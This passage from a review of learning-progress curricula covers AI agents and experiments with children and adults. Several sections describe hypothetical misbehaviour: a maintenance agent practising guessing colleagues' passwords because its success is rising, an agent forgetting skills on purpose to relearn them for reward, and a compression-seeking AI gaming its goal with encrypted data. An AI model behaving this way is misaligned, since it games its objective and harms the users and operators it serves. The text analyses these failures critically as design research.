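In MAGELLAN, ε, the share of practice chosen at random, falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, each of the four activities gets 5% of all practice from the random share. Repairing tests gets another 62.5% from the nonrandom share (0.8 × 0.25/0.32).

The agent can't get better at guessing random digits, so the 6 points of apparent progress are luck. That is about the average gap between two sets of 100 guesses when the true success rate is 50%. If the agent could measure its success perfectly, guessing would get only the 5% of practice that every activity gets, and repairing tests would get 82%. Quadrupling the number of attempts in each window halves the error, but longer windows also make the agent slower to notice real progress. Because the rule uses absolute scores, random gains and losses don't cancel over time as they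 would with signed scores, so the agent keeps giving extra practice to activities where its results are only noise.

As the agent improves, its choices change. Suppose that a few weeks later its success at repairing tests has risen only from 94% to 95%. Meanwhile, through occasional random attempts, its success at a fifth activity, speeding up slow code with a profiler, has risen from 10% to 35%. If the other three activities show no change, the agent now spends 81% of its practice on profiling and 7% on repairing tests. It has moved from an easier skill to a harder one without anyone ranking them by difficulty.

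Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, propose that human curiosity works this way. Under their hypothesis, an infant would rather learn how commands to its arm move its hand than predict the movement of a wall, which is too easy, or the colour of the next car to pass the window, which is unlearnable. The infant would end up preferring things of medium complexity without having to measure complexity. Experiments have since tested the hypothesis directly by letting adults and children choose freely among activities.

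### Robots and a simulated voice

In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner published an early system of this kind, the Playground Experiment. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat, with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit with its leg. When the robot made sounds while looking at a second robot, the second robot imitated them. The learning robot could turn its head, open and close its mouth, rock its leg and make sounds, but it started with no knowledge of what these actions did.

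One part of the robot's software predicted the results of its movements. Another part tracked how quickly those predictions were improving for different kinds of movement in different situations, and usually chose a movement from wherever they had improved most. After a period of random movement, the robot concentrated on acting towards objects, and then on the action that worked on each object. It learned to push and grasp things and to exchange simple sounds with the other robot, though nobody had assigned it any of these skills. Every run produced a series of stages, but the details varied and some runs reversed the order.

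The Playground robot sought progress in prediction. Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014), in *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, used progress in competence, in a simulated infant learning to control a realistic model of the vocal tract. Their method is called goal babbling: the learner picks a result to aim for and then works out a movement, instead of trying movements to see what happens. The learner repeats four steps:

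1. It picks a target sound, described by six numbers, from a region where its competence has recently been rising.
2. It uses what it has learned so far to choose a motor command of eighteen numbers that should produce the sound.
3. It listens to the result and scores its competence as e^(−d), where d is the distance between the target and the sound it made. A perfect match scores 1, and a distance of 1 scores 0.37.
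4. It updates its model of the vocal tract and its record of where competence is rising. Regions where competence is falling get almost no weight, so this is a form of signed progress.

Moulin-Frier and colleagues ran the simulation nine times, with 240,000 vocalisations in each run. In seven runs, the learner began with a mixture of silence and poorly formed sounds, and in seven it then went through a stage of mainly poorly formed sounds. Four runs had a third stage of mainly well-formed, syllable-like sounds, and two others reached such a stage earlier. In another experiment, the learner could also choose to imitate adult sounds. At first it made no progress by imitating and mostly explored on its own. It imitated more once its control had improved enough to make progress that way, and went back to exploring when it could copy the adult sounds well.

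Infants also go from squeals to vowel-like sounds to babbling, and the speech around them strongly influences their sounds only from about ten months. This resemblance is suggestive, but part of the order comes from the vocal tract. The simulated tract is silent at rest, and two controlled sounds in a row are harder to produce than one. Other learners that start from silence and gradually improve might therefore pass through similar stages. The simulation shows that learning progress could produce the infant sequence, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

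### Language-model agents that predict their own progress

A robot that chooses among a few dozen regions can keep a record for each, but an agent whose goals are sentences may have too many goals for that. Gaven and colleagues studied this problem in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent picks up objects, grows plants and raises animals. They gave the agent 25,000 goals, each a combination of an instruction and a set of objects. The instruction was impossible in 80% of them, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants at the bottom of the food chain. Only 0.1% of the goals involved raising carnivores. An agent that chose at random would try each goal about twenty times in the 500,000 attempts allowed, which is too few to estimate its success rate reliably, let alone a change in that rate.

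MAGELLAN avoids this problem by having the agent predict its own success. A separately trained version of the agent's language model estimates the probability that the agent will achieve a given goal. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the current estimate and one from an older saved version of the estimator. Practising one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals, so the agent can judge its progress on goals it has hardly tried.

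Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached at least 90% success in every category of goal without help from experts. Agents that chose goals uniformly, or tracked progress separately for each goal, mastered only some categories. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately. This is good evidence that choosing goals by learning progress can help a language-model agent learn. However, Gaven and colleagues used a small model and a tightly controlled game, and they advise against generalising the result to open-ended learning in the real world.

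*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) combined MAGELLAN with an agent that turns mastered goals into reusable skills. The combined system got further in a game similar to Minecraft than the alternatives tested, but every agent in the comparison used MAGELLAN to select goals, so the result doesn't show whether learning progress helped. In *What to Practice Next?* (2026), a method that ranks tasks by predicted progress had higher average success on new tasks than uniform choice in all six combinations of language model and benchmark.

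Progress in prediction is harder to use with these agents, because many of them learn from the text in their context without changes to their underlying network. The formula requires the model's prediction of an observation after it has learned from that observation. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in general environments, a model that learns only from its context can't provide this through its ordinary predictions. They propose measuring how much better the model predicts everything that follows when it has seen the observation than when it hasn't. They also prove that this substitute is a biased measure of what the agent has learned.

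### Progress towards what?

The experiments show that learning progress can be a good guide to what an agent should practise, but the formula does not measure whether a goal is worth achieving. If the maintenance agent's success at guessing its colleagues' passwords also rose from 30% to 55%, its progress would be 0.25, the same as for repairing tests, and it would practise the two equally often. This follows from the formula itself, which uses only success rates and does not include the operator's request for reliability.

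*OMNI* (2023) warns of a milder version of the problem, in which an agent guided by learning progress can be distracted by endless variations of uninteresting tasks. To prevent this, it asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting and multiplies the weights of the boring ones by 0.001. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what a person would want to learn next may not be what helps a machine learn. Their objection is fair if the aim is efficient learning, but choosing goals that people want pursued requires human judgement, which learning progress lacks. Even so, people can find a task interesting, such as breaking into computers, without permitting an agent to do it.

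Learning progress also makes an agent spend less effort on a skill just when the skill becomes useful. The maintenance agent practises repairing tests most while it still fails about half the time, and gives them only 7% of its effort once it succeeds 95% of the time. The simulated infant similarly imitated adults less after learning to copy them. This is sensible for practice, since there is little left to learn, but an operator wants the agent to keep repairing tests for as long as tests keep breaking. Learning progress is therefore a poor rule for allocating work, including the work an agent does when it practises on a live library.

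Under some measures of learning progress, an agent can also gain reward by forgetting a skill and relearning it. Suppose success at repairing tests falls from 90% to 40% and then climbs back to 90%. Signed progress adds up to −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, but absolute progress adds up to 1.0, and a rule that treats negative scores as zero gives 0.5. An agent trained to maximise either of the last two totals would have a reason to forget skills on purpose and relearn them. This risk is inferred from the arithmetic. The forgetting that Moulin-Frier and colleagues observed was accidental, and their learner sometimes went back to explore the parts it had forgotten. An agent that uses progress only to choose its next goal isn't trying to maximise a total, so it has no incentive to forget, though forgetting can still draw it back to old goals.

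The same problem arises on a larger scale if progress is an AI's final goal. The article *unforeseen maximum* recounts a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in which Schmidhuber proposed progress in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, expecting it to lead to science and art. In the discussion afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would do better by building devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the keys. A million zeros, once encrypted, look random and take about a million bits to store. With a key of a few hundred bits, an AI that knows the encryption method can compress them to almost nothing. It has then made nearly a million bits of progress without learning anything about the world, and it can repeat this with a new key. Nobody has built an AI to test this, but the encryption trick satisfies Schmidhuber's criterion with far less effort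 than science does.

Even when an agent uses progress only to select goals, its choices depend on how someone has divided its activities. If the maintenance agent treats each of ten colleagues' passwords as a separate activity, each with a progress of 0.25, password guessing gets ten times as much weight as repairing tests. Combining activities can hide progress. If the agent improves from 30% to 55% on one kind of test and declines from 55% to 30% on another, its average over equal numbers of both doesn't change.

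Those two cases are hypothetical, but the Little-Zoo experiments show how much the division matters. One method used groups of goals that experts had drawn up, with all the impossible goals in a single group, and it learned faster than MAGELLAN. When exploring at random, it picked one of five groups and so tried an impossible goal a fifth of the time, whereas MAGELLAN picked among individual goals and tried an impossible one four times out of five. The experts' knowledge of what was possible gave their method an advantage that the progress score couldn't provide. An agent is also limited to goals it can represent. If the maintenance agent can't represent asking users which failures bother them most, it will never choose to do so, however useful the answer would be.

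Progress on a goal also doesn't measure what the goal makes possible later. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) sets out three conditions that together make it optimal to practise whatever will improve most: every task matters equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising one doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. None of these conditions holds for the maintenance agent. Repairing the tests matters more to the operator than tidying the code, and reliable tests make it much easier to learn to rewrite the parser safely.

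They tested the consequences in Craftax, a survival game in which they defined 256 goals. When all the goals mattered equally, choosing by absolute progress beat both uniform choice and a preference for goals of intermediate difficulty. But when only one goal mattered, agents that chose by progress reached an underground dungeon in just 2% of attempts after about 1.5 billion steps, and never placed a furnace or collected 64 pieces of wood. Agents that also used a language model's advice about which goals would help with others and which were ready to be practised reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, placed a furnace in 79% and collected the wood in 17%.

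Part of this gap comes from how Pappalardo and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave every goal except the target an importance of zero, so the progress rule could adjust only how often the agent practised the target, and the agent had to choose evenly among the other goals. But the results also show a weakness in the rule itself, because until an agent first collects 64 pieces of wood, its measured progress on that goal is zero, as it would be for an impossible goal. The language model's advice helped because it gave the agent a reason to practise collecting smaller amounts first.

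When goals differ in importance, Pappalardo and colleagues multiply the expected progress on each by a weight. This also deals with the password problem. If the operator gives repairing tests a weight of 1 and guessing passwords a weight of 0, the agent's progress at guessing no longer counts. But the operator has to supply the weights, because the agent can't work them out from its own successes and failures.

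## Do people choose by learning progress? Experiments with adults and children

To test whether people choose by learning progress, researchers can offer them activities of different difficulty, pay everyone the same whatever they do, and record what they choose. People who seek progress should leave an activity once they have mastered it and give up on one they can't learn. Four experiments published between 2021 and 2024 used this design, three with adults and one with young children. In all four, a measure of progress helped predict people's choices. But the researchers calculated progress in three different ways, and other signals such as novelty and success rate mattered too.

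### Adults and an activity nobody can learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed the choices of 382 adults, whom they recruited online and paid a dollar each regardless of performance. On every turn, participants picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out at once whether they were right. The families differed in how hard their tastes were to predict:

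- In the easiest family, the monsters varied in a single feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined what they ate.
- In a slightly harder family, two features varied but only one of them mattered.
- In the hardest family that people could learn, the food depended on a combination of two features.
- In the last family, the computer picked the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

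Everyone made 15 compulsory guesses on each family, then 250 on whichever families they chose. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

Participants without an aim spent 33% of their free turns on the easiest family and 23% on the random one. Those told to learn spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. They learned more overall. Of the 196 told to learn, 88 mastered all three learnable families (at least 13 correct guesses out of 15), compared with 52 of the 186 who had no aim. But the instruction also led many of them to keep working at something they couldn't learn. Designers give an open-ended robot much the same instruction when they tell it to learn as much as possible.

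Ten and colleagues then looked for a formula that would predict each person's choices. Their main model gives every family a value:

value = w₁ × (success rate) + w₂ × (learning progress)

The success rate is the share of the person's last 15 guesses at that family that were right. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the share of right guesses in the first ten of those 15 and the share in the last nine. In the model, people choose a family more often when its value is higher. The researchers fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ separately for each person.

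They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare this model with versions that used only one of the signals and with random choice. AIC measures how badly a model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. The model with both signals averaged 492, against 693 for random choice. It had the best score for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others, and on average it beat each person's next-best model by about 22 points.

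The model still leaves much of people's choices unexplained. Its score of 492 means that on a typical turn it gave a probability of about 38% to the family the person chose, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The fit also doesn't show that people sought progress. A model that includes progress would also fit people well if they avoided activities on which their performance was changing, since their w₂ would be negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.08 for people without an aim and 0.06 for those told to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in both groups. Many participants must therefore have had negative weights. People's choices were sensitive to progress, as Ten and colleagues put it, but on average they favoured it only slightly.

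Two extra sentences of instructions reversed the sign of the average weight on success rate. It was 0.26 for people given no aim, who tended to choose what they were good at, and −0.23 for people told to learn, who tended to choose what they were bad at.

Progress measured over 15 guesses is also very noisy. Someone guessing at random will show about 14 percentage points of apparent progress on average. Some of the model's estimated sensitivity to progress may therefore be a response to lucky and unlucky runs.

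The experiment better supports the idea that following progress helps people learn. Ten and colleagues found that, among participants with a strongly positive weight on progress and little weight on success rate, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who chose whatever they were worst at. The difference arose largely because the second group, unlike the first, drifted towards the random family after about 80 turns. However, the researchers sorted people by strategy afterwards rather than assigning the strategies, so the people who followed progress may have been better learners for other reasons.

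### When to leave, and where to go next

A person who is free to explore must decide when to stop an activity and what to do next. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* studied these two decisions separately in 55 students, average age 20, who took part for course credit. They played a hiding game with three cartoon characters. When a player clicked on a character, it hid behind a long hedge, and the player clicked where they thought it would come out. The player could then choose the same character again or switch. Players got no advice about where the characters hid and no reward for guessing well.

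Each character hid near a favourite spot, which changed from time to time. One scattered its hiding places widely but seldom changed spots, another kept them close together but changed spots often, and the third was in between. The game ended once any character had hidden 35 times, which took 74 turns on average.

The researchers used a statistical learner to estimate each player's prediction error, the distance between where the player expected the character to appear and where it did. Progress was the previous error minus the latest one, so it was negative when a guess was worse than the one before. They measured novelty by how little the player had used a character. They also allowed for people switching at random.

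Players were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. An extra standard deviation of progress lowered the likelihood of leaving by about 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%). Novelty had no clear effect on leaving (p = 0.09), but it influenced where players went next more than progress did.

The same four researchers then recruited 102 children around their fourth birthday, in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, to play a touchscreen version of the game (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*). They analysed 87 of the children and left out the rest, mostly because those children had played too little for the model to work. The children played for about four minutes and 28 turns on average. If a child got distracted, the experimenter asked whether they wanted to play more.

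The table shows how much a one-unit advantage in novelty or expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character over the alternative. The last column gives the resulting probability of choosing a character that would otherwise have had an even chance.

| Players | Signal | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Novelty | 2.39 (1.81 to 3.19) | 71% |
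| Adults | Expected progress | 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) | 56% |
| Children | Novelty | 1.34 (1.16 to 1.58) | 57% |
| Children | Expected progress | 1.42 (1.02 to 1.99) | 59% |

Novelty influenced adults' choices much more than expected progress did, though its influence faded as the game went on. Among children, the two effects were about the same size. But the interval for the effect of expected progress on children's choices nearly includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Expected prediction error had no detectable effect on where children went next, so they weren't simply heading for the characters that were hardest to predict.

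Expected progress in this model has a narrower meaning than the name suggests. Suppose a player's usual error with a character is E and their latest error is e. The model expects the next error to be E + α(e − E), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Expected progress is the latest error minus the expected one:

e − [E + α(e − E)] = (1 − α)(e − E)

If the usual error is 10, the latest is 30 and α is 0.3, the expected next error is 16, so expected progress is 14. If the latest error had been 10, expected progress would be zero. Expected progress is therefore high whenever the player's last guess at a character was unusually bad. With an erratic character, a very bad guess will usually be followed by a better one even if the player learns nothing. This model can't distinguish a child who goes back to a character to make up for a bad guess from one who goes back because there is something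 to learn.

The children's study also looked for a link between interest in progress and success at learning. As a group, the children did not get measurably better at the game (p = 0.42), but some of them improved and others didn't. Those who improved tended to stay with a character while they were making progress and to leave when progress dried up. Those who did not improve stuck with familiar characters and were more likely to leave when they were making progress. (One sentence in the results gives the opposite direction for this last effect, but the coefficient and the discussion agree on it.)

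Following progress may have helped the successful children learn, but Poli and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, since children who find the game hard may retreat to what they know. They also suggest that some children may have been looking for moments when the character did something unexpected, rather than trying to guess well. They found no evidence that good and poor learners differed in how much expected progress influenced their choice of the next character.

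### Progress before the first success

All these measures of progress depend on a visible change in performance. But someone trying to open a combination lock gets closer with each combination they rule out, even though every attempt fails until the last. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress. A person can infer it from what they know about the problem and what they have already tried, before their performance changes.

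In an experiment to test whether people choose goals this way, 175 students at the University of California, Berkeley, played an alchemy game for course credit. On each turn, a player chose a potion to brew and then added ingredients to a cauldron one at a time. The flask filled if the player added the right ingredients in the right order, and otherwise stayed empty. Each recipe had only one solution, which never changed.

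Players could choose among six goals. Two were potions made from two of four basic ingredients, with 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences. Another two were potions made from all four basic ingredients, with 24 possible sequences. The last two goals were to make the same four-ingredient potions by combining two of four ready-made potions, again with 12 possible sequences. One of the four-ingredient recipes was the two short recipes in sequence, so a player who noticed this could work it out with little trial and error. The other four-ingredient recipe could not be worked out this way.

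The computer chose the potion for 12 turns, and then players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. They received no bonus for success, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes. At the end, the researchers tested them on every potion without feedback.

Molinaro and colleagues measured latent progress on an unsolved potion as

L = 1 − (different orders tried) / (possible orders)

and set L to 0 once the player had solved it. L is really the share of possibilities still left, so it falls as the player gets closer. After nine failures on a potion with 12 possible orders, L is 0.25. Ordinary learning progress is still zero, because the player has failed every time.

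The best model combined L with the player's recent success rate, and both weights were negative on average. The negative weight on success makes people avoid potions they can already brew, and the negative weight on L attracts them to potions they have nearly worked out. The next table shows this for a player choosing among three potions. It uses roughly the average weights in the study (−4 for success and −2.8 for L) and ignores that the model updates its values gradually.

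| Potion | Success rate | L | Value | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved, 9 of 12 orders tried | 0 | 0.25 | −0.7 | 84% |
| Unsolved, 1 of 12 orders tried | 0 | 0.92 | −2.6 | 13% |
| Solved | 1 | 0 | −4.0 | 3% |

Molinaro and colleagues compared five models, all of which included success rate, and estimated what share of the group each one accounted for. The model that added only latent progress accounted for 63%. A model that also included a preference for potions with related recipes accounted for 22%, and the model with ordinary learning progress for 12%. Latent progress still did best when the researchers allowed for people's tendency to repeat their last choice, and when they counted a potion as solved only after three successes.

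Players' behaviour also suggests they kept track of what they had ruled out. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), which compares these players with language models, reports that many of them tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, pairing the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. One student told Molinaro and colleagues about using permutation methods from a maths class.

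This is good evidence that people can be drawn to a goal on which their results have not yet improved. It is weaker evidence against ordinary learning progress, because the researchers designed the game to separate the two kinds of progress, with rare early successes and recipes that a player could solve in a single step, unlike a skill such as playing the violin. None of the five models included both kinds, so the study doesn't show whether people use both. L also doesn't separate wanting to learn a recipe from wanting to finish what one has started, since both would draw a player to the potion with the fewest orders left.

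Latent progress could help machines distinguish an impossible goal from one they have not achieved yet, since the ordinary measure scores both as zero. Suppose the maintenance agent knows that one of 24 recent changes broke a test. After ruling out 18, it has made a lot of latent progress, although the test still fails. But calculating latent progress requires a list of possible solutions, and there is no such list for rewriting a parser. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to their game and that other uses will need a more general definition.

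### Different people, different formulas

The averages in all of these experiments hide large differences between people. When Molinaro and colleagues grouped players by behaviour, the largest group, of 75, learned most of the recipes and used the relation between the long and short ones to save time. Another 53 did fairly well but struggled with the four-ingredient potions, and 39 switched often and learned little. The remaining eight kept brewing a few potions they had already mastered. They succeeded on 67% of their turns when they could choose the potion and on only 46% when the researchers chose it. One player who stuck to a few potions explained, "I used the one that let me win each time."

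A larger version of the hiding game only partly reproduced the earlier result for adults. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Koolen and colleagues, 2024) tested 70 current or recent students with four animals in each of three settings. Players again preferred novel animals, but expected progress influenced the next choice only among those who rated themselves above average on insistence on sameness, a trait that includes a dislike of change. Players who rated themselves lower preferred animals on which they expected to make small errors. With parents' ratings instead, expected progress had no significant effect in either group, though the groups had only 14 and 17 people. If this pattern is real, an effect of progress in a whole group may come from only some of its members.

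Earlier experiments with adults had found that learning progress had no effect on choice. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* describes one in which people chose among 64 games and reported how much they thought they had improved. Their reports didn't predict what they played next. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games that were new to them. This makes it less likely that people choose by consciously asking where they are improving. But they may be poor judges of their own progress, so it could still influence them without their being aware of it.

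In the most natural test with young children so far, *Guiding Curiosity* (2026) observed 56 children aged three and a half as they played freely, away from a screen, with three new toys. Progress in performance predicted how long the children stayed engaged with each toy. Progress in information, meaning how much a child could learn from what happened, predicted engagement with only one toy. The two kinds of progress were only weakly correlated, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

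The choice of formula causes a similar problem in the adult studies. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, point out that learning progress has no standard formula and that the alternatives predict different behaviour. Suppose a character in the hiding game moves to a new spot and a player's guesses suddenly get worse. The signed formula, which the hiding-game studies used, predicts that someone attracted to progress will be more inclined to leave, while the absolute formula, which Ten and colleagues used, predicts that they will stay.

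Chartouny and colleagues favour the absolute version. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few turns after the task changed, and a mental arithmetic experiment in which absolute progress explained behaviour better than signed progress. They also call for experiments that compare the formulas on the same task. Until someone runs these, the monster and hiding-game experiments support a family of related ideas, but an engineer could not use them to decide which formula to build.

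Exploration also changes with age. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* found that older children switched more between the things a toy could do, were less likely to keep repeating one of them, and stopped exploring sooner. Most of these differences came from tasks with new toys. The study modelled whether children carried on or switched but didn't measure learning progress, so it doesn't show whether children follow progress more as they grow up.

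*Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* reports that eight-month-olds already differ in how closely their looking time follows the amount of information an event offers. In a follow-up of 60 of these infants, those whose looking followed information more closely tended to have higher IQ scores at three and a half. The families were mostly white and well educated, and the researchers departed from their registered plan in three ways, which they explain. Curiosity might help children learn, or something else about a child might produce both the curiosity and the higher scores.

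Studies that test whether choosing what to learn about improves learning don't always find a benefit. In *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants’ novel word learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no sign that this kind of choice helped infants aged 20 to 23 months learn new words. So a rule that describes how learners choose may not help them learn more.

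### A menu of harmless choices

The experiments make it likely that learning progress influences what people choose to do when nothing is at stake. Novelty, success rate and probably other factors also influence these choices. *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, which also gave people several activities including an impossible one, found that models combining several intrinsic rewards fitted better than models with only one. An agent that followed progress alone would therefore imitate people's choices poorly. Copying the whole mixture would not be straightforward either, because the weight of each reward differs between people and can change with the instructions.

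The people in these studies were also a narrow group, mainly students, online workers and the children of middle-class Dutch families, and they played for minutes or at most about an hour. The first hiding-game study dropped four players who never switched character, and the later version with animals discarded everything players did after the point at which they said they had become bored. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of curiosity, but they make the results a better guide to interested people than to people in general. None of the experiments followed anyone long enough to see how they chose a hobby or a career.

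The biggest limitation of these experiments for anyone designing an AI agent is that the experimenters chose the options. Adults chose among four families of monsters, three cartoon characters or six potions, and a bad choice wasted a few minutes at most. Molinaro and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory often invent their own goals, which the study's game didn't allow.

None of the four experiments included a goal that would hurt someone. A person who simply follows learning progress would therefore make the same choices as one who follows it but refuses to harm anyone, so the results can't show which of the two the participants resemble. The results also can't show that following progress keeps a learner away from harm. A useful test would add an activity that people can get better at but have reason to avoid, such as working out other players' passwords. If participants improved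 quickly when they tried it but then avoided it, something other than progress would have to explain why.

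## Competence and the right level of difficulty

Competence motivation is the wish to be able to do things, and White's effectance was an early version of it. An agent can seek novelty or surprise without goals, as Colas and colleagues point out, but competence is always relative to a goal.

Wanting to be able to do something is different from wanting to get better at it. Suppose the maintenance agent has practised restoring the library from a backup, and succeeded in 98 of its last 100 attempts and 98 of the 100 before. Its learning progress is zero, so a rule based on progress gives it no reason to practise again. An agent that values the ability itself still has a reason to practise if the skill would otherwise fade. The operator would probably want it to keep practising too, just as fire crews keep rehearsing drills they already know well.

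The simplest way to build competence motivation into a machine is to make the reward equal to the success rate. But then the easiest goals give the highest reward, and the agent could get almost the full reward by correcting formatting errors forever. Eight players in the alchemy game similarly kept brewing potions they had already mastered. Psychologists have therefore often combined competence with a preference for challenge. According to the principle of optimal challenge, people choose tasks of intermediate difficulty because very easy tasks bore them and very hard ones frustrate them.

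### Adults choose how hard to play

Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, let 52 adults choose the difficulty of a computer game. In each game, 25 dots crossed the screen, and the player pressed the space bar as each one reached a line in the middle. Faster dots made the game harder. Players earned $12 an hour however well they did, and had to play for at least 20 minutes and complete at least 70 games. Their reports of their own improvement didn't predict what they played next.

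One group of players chose among 7 speeds, another among 64, and a third among 64 with the option to request a new pattern of dots at the same speed. In all three groups, players tended to move to faster games as the session went on, and their accuracy fell. At the average rate of decline, accuracy fell over 70 games by about 7 percentage points with 7 speeds, 23 points with 64, and 28 points when players could also request new patterns.

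The layout of the menu may explain part of this. The menu of 64 speeds had the slowest game at the top left and the fastest at the bottom right, so someone who worked through it in reading order would also have gone from easy to hard. The menu of 7 speeds was in random order, and players still moved towards faster games, though much more slowly and over a narrower range.

Players also tried games far beyond their skill. Everyone offered 7 speeds tried the fastest one, and so did most of those offered 64, although players hit only about 10% of the dots at that speed and could not have mastered the game. A simple preference for medium difficulty doesn't explain this. Baranes and colleagues suggest that people were trying both to find out what the available tasks were like and to become good at as many of them as possible. Trying an impossible game served the first aim and took about five seconds.

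The evidence for the second aim is that people practised. They repeated games much more often than if they had chosen at random, and early in the session they mostly repeated games of medium difficulty. Players who could request a new pattern tended to ask for one at speeds they handled well, and to replay the same pattern at speeds they found hard.

The players had little idea how fast they were improving. Their perceived improvement at a game had a correlation of only 0.10 with their actual improvement, but 0.58 with their average score. They seem to have judged their progress by how well they were doing. Few of them improved much in one session, so there was little progress to notice. Still, the result suggests that choosing by difficulty has a practical advantage, because a success rate is easier to observe than a change in that rate.

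Young children also seem to decide whether to attempt a challenge based on how well they believe they did on earlier difficult tasks, according to a study led by Sarah Kiefer and reported in the Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026). This lets a child match difficulty to ability without an adult setting the level. However, it depends on the child's judgement, and a child who wrongly believes they failed may give up on something they could learn.

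### A language model that sets its own exercises

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with a similar rule. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and the proposer earns a reward when the solver succeeds sometimes but not always. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles and trains without any human-written problems.

Every task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Training repeats four steps:

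1. The model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a new one that is meant to be different.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned module or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts valid tasks, and the researchers use eight attempts to estimate how often it succeeds.
4. Python checks the answers, and the system updates the model on its performance in both roles.

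If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The table compares this with a reward for competence and with learning progress, for tasks on which the solver's success rate has stopped changing.

| Successes in eight attempts | Success rate | Reward for competence | Learning progress | Absolute Zero's reward |
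|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With eight attempts per task, the proposer's average reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Although 1 − s is greatest when s is just above zero, the solver usually fails an almost impossible task all eight times, and the proposer then gets nothing. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. This is highest when p is about 0.26. For a task that the solver can do once in a hundred attempts, the proposer gets only 0.07 on average. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes rewards of this general kind, which peak when the solver succeeds at an intermediate rate, as measures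 of "learnability".

Zhao and colleagues say the model learns to propose tasks that maximise its own learning progress, but the reward depends on the solver's success rate, not on whether that rate is changing. A task on which the solver is stuck at 25% keeps earning 0.75. The noisy television problem would arise here too, because a program that printed a random 0 or 1 would earn about 0.5 however long the solver practised. The ban on Python's random module and the requirement that a program give identical outputs on repeated runs exclude most such programs.

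### What the difficulty reward contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised for code, improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its type, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. Larger models gained more overall, with 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that uses human-written problems.

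A model can learn a lot from exercises it writes for itself, but rewarding it for their difficulty seems to have contributed little to the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model to solve tasks but only prompted it to propose them, its overall average still rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. Also training it to propose tasks, with a reward for difficulty, brought the average to 46.8%. Showing the model its earlier tasks, so that it could write different ones, added 3 points, about twice as much as the difficulty reward.

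*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the coding model. The average on coding was 56.9% with the difficulty reward and 55.0% when only the solver was trained. On mathematics, the difficulty reward made no visible difference (47.7% against 48.0%), although there was only one run without it.

Training the proposer may matter more in longer runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems. When the proposer was not trained, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write and ran out of useful practice.

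### The "uh-oh moment"

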